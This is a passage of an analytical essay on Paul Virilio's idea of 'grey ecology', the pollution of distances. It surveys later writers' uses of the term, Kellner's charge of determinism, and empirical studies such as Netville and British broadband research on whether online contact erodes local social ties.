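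His other remedy was a politics of rhythm. He argued that seasons, religious services, Sundays and sabbaths used to give life several tempos, and that continuous acceleration was replacing them with one. He wanted to protect "chronodiversity", a variety of rhythms, as conservationists protect a variety of species. This partly answers Rhuthmos, who took him to be asking only for everything to slow down. But if different groups still live at different tempos, as the letter argued, this variety is not as close to disappearing as Virilio thought.

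Virilio gave only one working example, the time offices that Milan and other Italian cities had set up, where unions, transport operators and employees discussed how to coordinate the city's timetables. This example sits uneasily with his statement elsewhere in the same book that he did not believe in local solutions, since a municipal office is a local solution. It also fits poorly with his concern about the pollution of distances, because a successful time office may reduce the time commuters spend getting to work, which a grey ecologist would have to count as a loss.

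## How have other writers used the idea, and is its social claim true?

After the La Rochelle lectures appeared in English in 2010, several writers adopted the term "grey ecology", but few meant quite the same thing by it. Some still used it to discuss distance, while others used it to argue for slowness or to object to progress in general.

### What became of distance

Burk (2011), who translated the lectures, stretched the term a long way in *A Grey Ecology is Needed Now More Than Ever*. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, he assigned the tsunami to green ecology because it came from nature. He wanted grey ecology to examine people's "almost fanatical" faith in progress and keep it from going too far, and nuclear power was his main example. He even thought that workers protesting in Wisconsin that year were demanding a grey ecology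 in government and education.

The essay never mentions distance, and a meltdown is a poor example of lost distance because, like a shipwreck, it happens in one place. Burk hoped that people elsewhere would share the pain of those in Japan and Libya through global networks and find the courage to demand change, whereas Virilio blamed the same networks for polluting distances.

In his 2022 introduction to the lectures, Burk restored distance to the idea. He suggested that people need some distance, in space and in time, to grow as individuals, and that they lose it when everything is available at once. He called grey ecology a complement to the "three ecologies" of Félix Guattari, a psychoanalyst and philosopher whose work Virilio had published. These are the mind, social life and the natural environment. Virilio would add scale, which can affect all three together. For example, when a fast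 train turns a town into a suburb of Paris, builders develop the fields, neighbours change, and Paris feels closer.

Burk's remedy was art that takes time. He admired the sculptor Giuseppe Penone, who sees a river's slow shaping of a stone as similar to his own work. Burk hoped such slow practices would restore "chrono-diversity", the variety of rhythms Virilio wanted to protect. But such practices restore time more than distance, since a sculptor can spend a month on a stone without leaving the studio. Burk also recommended a kind of bodily stillness in fast surroundings, which is close to the inertia Virilio feared.

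The painter Joy Garnett similarly moved from distance to time. In *Towards a New Ecology of Time*, a chapter in a book that Armitage co-edited, Garnett (2012) mentioned the pollution of distances in her first sentence but later wrote of "a grey or temporal ecology". She takes military and news images from the Internet, leaves them until she begins to see new meanings in them, and repaints them in oils. She argues that this slows down both the painter and the viewer, because a hand can't work as fast as a network. Even the splashes of Abstract Expressionism, which once seemed fast, now look slow to her.

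Garnett, then, uses "grey ecology" to mean a remedy for the loss of distance, whereas Virilio meant the study of that loss. One of her series, *Predator*, shares its name with an American military drone whose crew can fire on people from another continent. The drone would have been a strong example of lost distance, but she wrote about the time a painting takes.

Hill (2020), in *Speed and Pessimism*, kept Virilio's focus on distance and connected it with mining. His example was *Kony 2012*, an online video in which the charity Invisible Children tried to make the warlord Joseph Kony so famous that governments would act against him. It reached 100 million views within a week. Viewers could see suffering far away but do little about it. They also watched on devices that depend on minerals such as cobalt and coltan from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups fight over the mines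 and force people to work in them.

Hill concluded that the pollution of distances and the pollution of substances go together, since instant pictures of far places require mines, data centres and fuel. A video call that replaces a flight still saves fuel, but by Hill's account it isn't clean. The point about mining doesn't depend on Kony, who is a loose example because his rebellion began in Uganda in the 1980s, before mobile phones created much demand for these minerals.

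Hill also applied Virilio to fitness trackers, though without using the term "grey ecology". A jogger covers real ground and gets tired, which by the argument of *Open Sky* should give them a sense of how far they have run. Yet Virilio dismissed jogging as "crazily aimless". Hill explains that a trajectory, for Virilio, meant going towards another person, whereas a jogger with a tracker runs to reach a number. On this reading, distance matters because there is someone at the other end. That is a better reason to value distance than the tiredness of crossing it, but it is also a reason to value trains, because they take people to each other.

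Cubitt dropped distance altogether. He linked Virilio's grey to "grey goo", a phrase from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book on nanotechnology for tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything. For Cubitt, the grey world is one in which people feel obliged to do whatever is technically possible, from bundling failed mortgages to sending rockets to Mars. This is close to Burk's 2011 complaint about progress.

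### Is Virilio too one-sided?

In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, the philosopher Douglas Kellner objected to Virilio's whole approach to technology. He argued that Virilio modelled all technology on weapons and so arrived at a "military-technological determinism", in which machines developed for war drive history and people have little say. Kellner discussed *Open Sky* but did not mention grey ecology.

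Kellner's counterexample was the computer. It began as a large machine controlled by armies, governments and corporations, and became a small one that people with little power could use to organise and argue. He thought that companies, governments and ordinary users were struggling over what the new technologies would do, and that Virilio had left this struggle out. But he accepted that most talk about technology was too cheerful and that Virilio was a useful corrective.

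Cubitt preferred to call Virilio an "epistemological determinist", citing Virilio's attack on "logicism", the habit of treating human behaviour as something to calculate. On Cubitt's reading, Virilio saw this habit as a source of power and not just a symptom of it. Cubitt's label suits grey ecology quite well, since transport planners who know a journey only as a number of minutes will never notice what travellers lose.

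But this only partly answers Kellner. If a way of thinking determines everything, people have no more say than they would if machines did. Cubitt himself thought Virilio overestimated the media's power, since technical glitches, economic errors and inventive audiences all limit it.

Hill defended Virilio's pessimism as a method. Virilio said that he always considered the worst, and compared himself to an art critic, whose job is to find fault. Hill argued that readers who have seen the worst possibility can then reject it. This is a fair defence of Virilio's warnings, since a warning can be one-sided and still be useful, but it doesn't cover his claims about what fast communication already does to people.

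### A society at two speeds

Cubitt also called Virilio "a prophet for the wealthy world". The charge is understandable, since only people who can afford fast travel and good connections are likely to find the Earth too small. But Virilio also considered everyone else in *Open Sky*, where he predicted that society would divide by speed as well as between North and South. The rich would live in real time in a virtual city that spanned the world, while the poor, without jobs or decent housing, would survive in the real space of local cities, which he called a great planetary suburb. He expected this division to run through all five continents.

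He illustrated the forecast with a clothing factory in western France. In 1988 its owner moved part of the work to Portugal, where women workers earned an average of 1,700 francs, compared with 7,000 in France. When Portuguese wages rose, he moved on to Morocco. In 1992 he began importing clothes from Korea that subcontractors had sewn in Bangladesh. The next year he found workshops in Vietnam that paid two francs an hour, but bigger buyers had got there first. The owner could move his orders to another continent within a year or two, while the women who sewed the clothes stayed where they were.

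So Virilio did consider the poor, but his forecast conflicts with his prediction that future generations would all feel shut in. If the poor still live at the slower speed, distance has not shrunk for them in the same way, and someone who walks two hours to a clinic would welcome a shorter trip. The pollution of distances would then mainly affect the rich, while the poor would suffer from neglect.

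Speed and wealth are also less closely linked than the forecast suggests. A delivery rider with a phone works in real time and may be badly paid. In the 1990s, Virilio described managers who belonged to the fast world but had little control over it. Their firms made them become subcontractors by threatening to dismiss them, and he expected remote work to spread into all the time people thought was their own.

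### Do distant friends make strangers of neighbours?

Virilio's most testable claim, also from *Open Sky*, is that bringing distant people closer pushes away friends, relatives and neighbours in proportion, and turns those nearby into strangers or even enemies. He thought that ports, stations and airports had begun this and that telecommunications made it worse. The claim matters to grey ecology because he wanted the new discipline to study how city life damages physical closeness between people.

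Hill made a milder claim, that screens let people avoid the risk and responsibility of meeting others in person. His extreme case was the *hikikomori*, people in Japan who withdraw from society and rarely leave home. The Japanese government estimated in 2010 that there were about 700,000 of them. But Hill noted that two of the main writers on the subject do not attribute the condition to digital culture, so the example does little to support Virilio.

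Sociologists and economists have tested parts of the claim, though not with Virilio in mind. Some early results seemed to support him. *Neighboring in Netville* (Hampton and Wellman, 2003) reviews a Pittsburgh study in which Kraut and colleagues (1998) followed people new to the Internet. Those who used it more talked slightly less with their families at home, had slightly smaller social circles and felt lonelier. The same team later found that heavy use was no longer associated with isolation once people had more experience. In a survey by Nie and Erbring (2000), 9 per cent of Internet users said they spent less time with friends, but 4 per cent said they spent more and most reported no change.

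Hampton and Wellman's own evidence came from a new suburb of 109 houses outside Toronto, which they called Netville. From late 1996 to January 1999, a consortium ran a trial there of free, always-on Internet access, more than 300 times faster than a dial-up modem. The consortium connected 64 of the houses. Residents of the other 45 expected to be connected but never were, apparently because the consortium was short of resources and miscommunicated with the builder. The researchers could therefore compare connected residents with similar people who had no connection. Hampton also lived in a basement flat in Netville for almost two years.

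The connected residents recognised three times as many neighbours by name as the others did, and talked regularly with twice as many. They made about 22 local phone calls a month, while the others made fewer than six. On average, they knew people up to 19 houses away, compared with 13 for the others. Many residents put chairs on their cramped front steps, where they could greet people walking past, while people in similar developments nearby sat in their back gardens.

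The strongest evidence against Virilio is that these residents' near and far contact rose together, whereas he expected one to fall as the other rose. They had slightly more contact with friends and relatives over 30 miles away than before they moved, while the unconnected residents had less.

Netville is still a small and unusual case. The main results cover only 56 people, and the trial took place before smartphones and social media. Connected residents visited 50% more neighbours than the others did, but how long people had lived there explained visits better than the connection did. The consortium also subscribed every connected household to a neighbourhood email list. Hampton and Wellman thought this list was one reason neighbours got to know each other in Netville but not in a similar wired suburb in Australia. So instant communication can bring neighbours together when someone sets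 it up for that purpose, but this case isn't evidence that it usually does.

The list also gave residents the kind of political tool that Kellner accused Virilio of overlooking. They used it to organise against the builder over faults in their houses, and more than half of the households joined. The builder, who was used to protests by fewer than a fifth of households, said he would never build another wired neighbourhood. Residents used the list again when the consortium ended the trial, but this time they lost. They kept the list and bought a slower connection from another company.

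*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022), a much larger British study, is less encouraging. It used household surveys that followed the same people over many years, up to 2017. By social capital, the researchers meant the networks, trust and habits of joining in that help people act together. Most British broadband ran over copper telephone lines, and a digital signal weakens along copper, so homes near the telephone exchange had faster connections. This was an accident, because engineers had designed the network in the 1930s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call. The researchers could therefore compare how people at different distances from an exchange changed after broadband took off in 2005.

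They found that living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange made people 4.7 per cent less likely to take part in civic and political organisations, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 28 per cent. Participation fell by 7.8 per cent for environmental, voluntary and scout groups, and by 19 per cent for political parties, though only about 3 per cent of people took part in a party to begin with. They found no significant effect on people's relationships with friends. This result counts against Virilio, who had listed friends first among the people who would become more distant.

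Living one kilometre closer to the exchange raised the share of people with broadband at home by only half a percentage point, but it lowered participation in organisations by 0.7 points. Because more people left organisations than gained broadband, having a connection cannot by itself explain the fall. The rest would have to come from faster and more reliable connections, or from something else about living near an exchange. Geraci and colleagues tried to rule out other causes by allowing for local trends. They also warned that many people did not know whether they had broadband, which makes the half-point figure uncertain.

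Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison in Germany but found no significant effect on social capital. They used the fact that some areas of East Germany had glass-fibre telephone lines that could not carry early broadband. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans used the Internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while people in Britain used it more for shopping and entertainment. If they are right, the effect depends on what people do with a fast connection, as Kellner would have expected.

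Even the British losses don't fit Virilio's explanation well. He thought people would neglect those nearby because they had grown closer to others far away, but someone who skips a party meeting to watch films at home has not grown closer to anybody. The political scientist Robert Putnam had already blamed television, which doesn't connect viewers with distant friends either, for part of a similar decline in American civic life.
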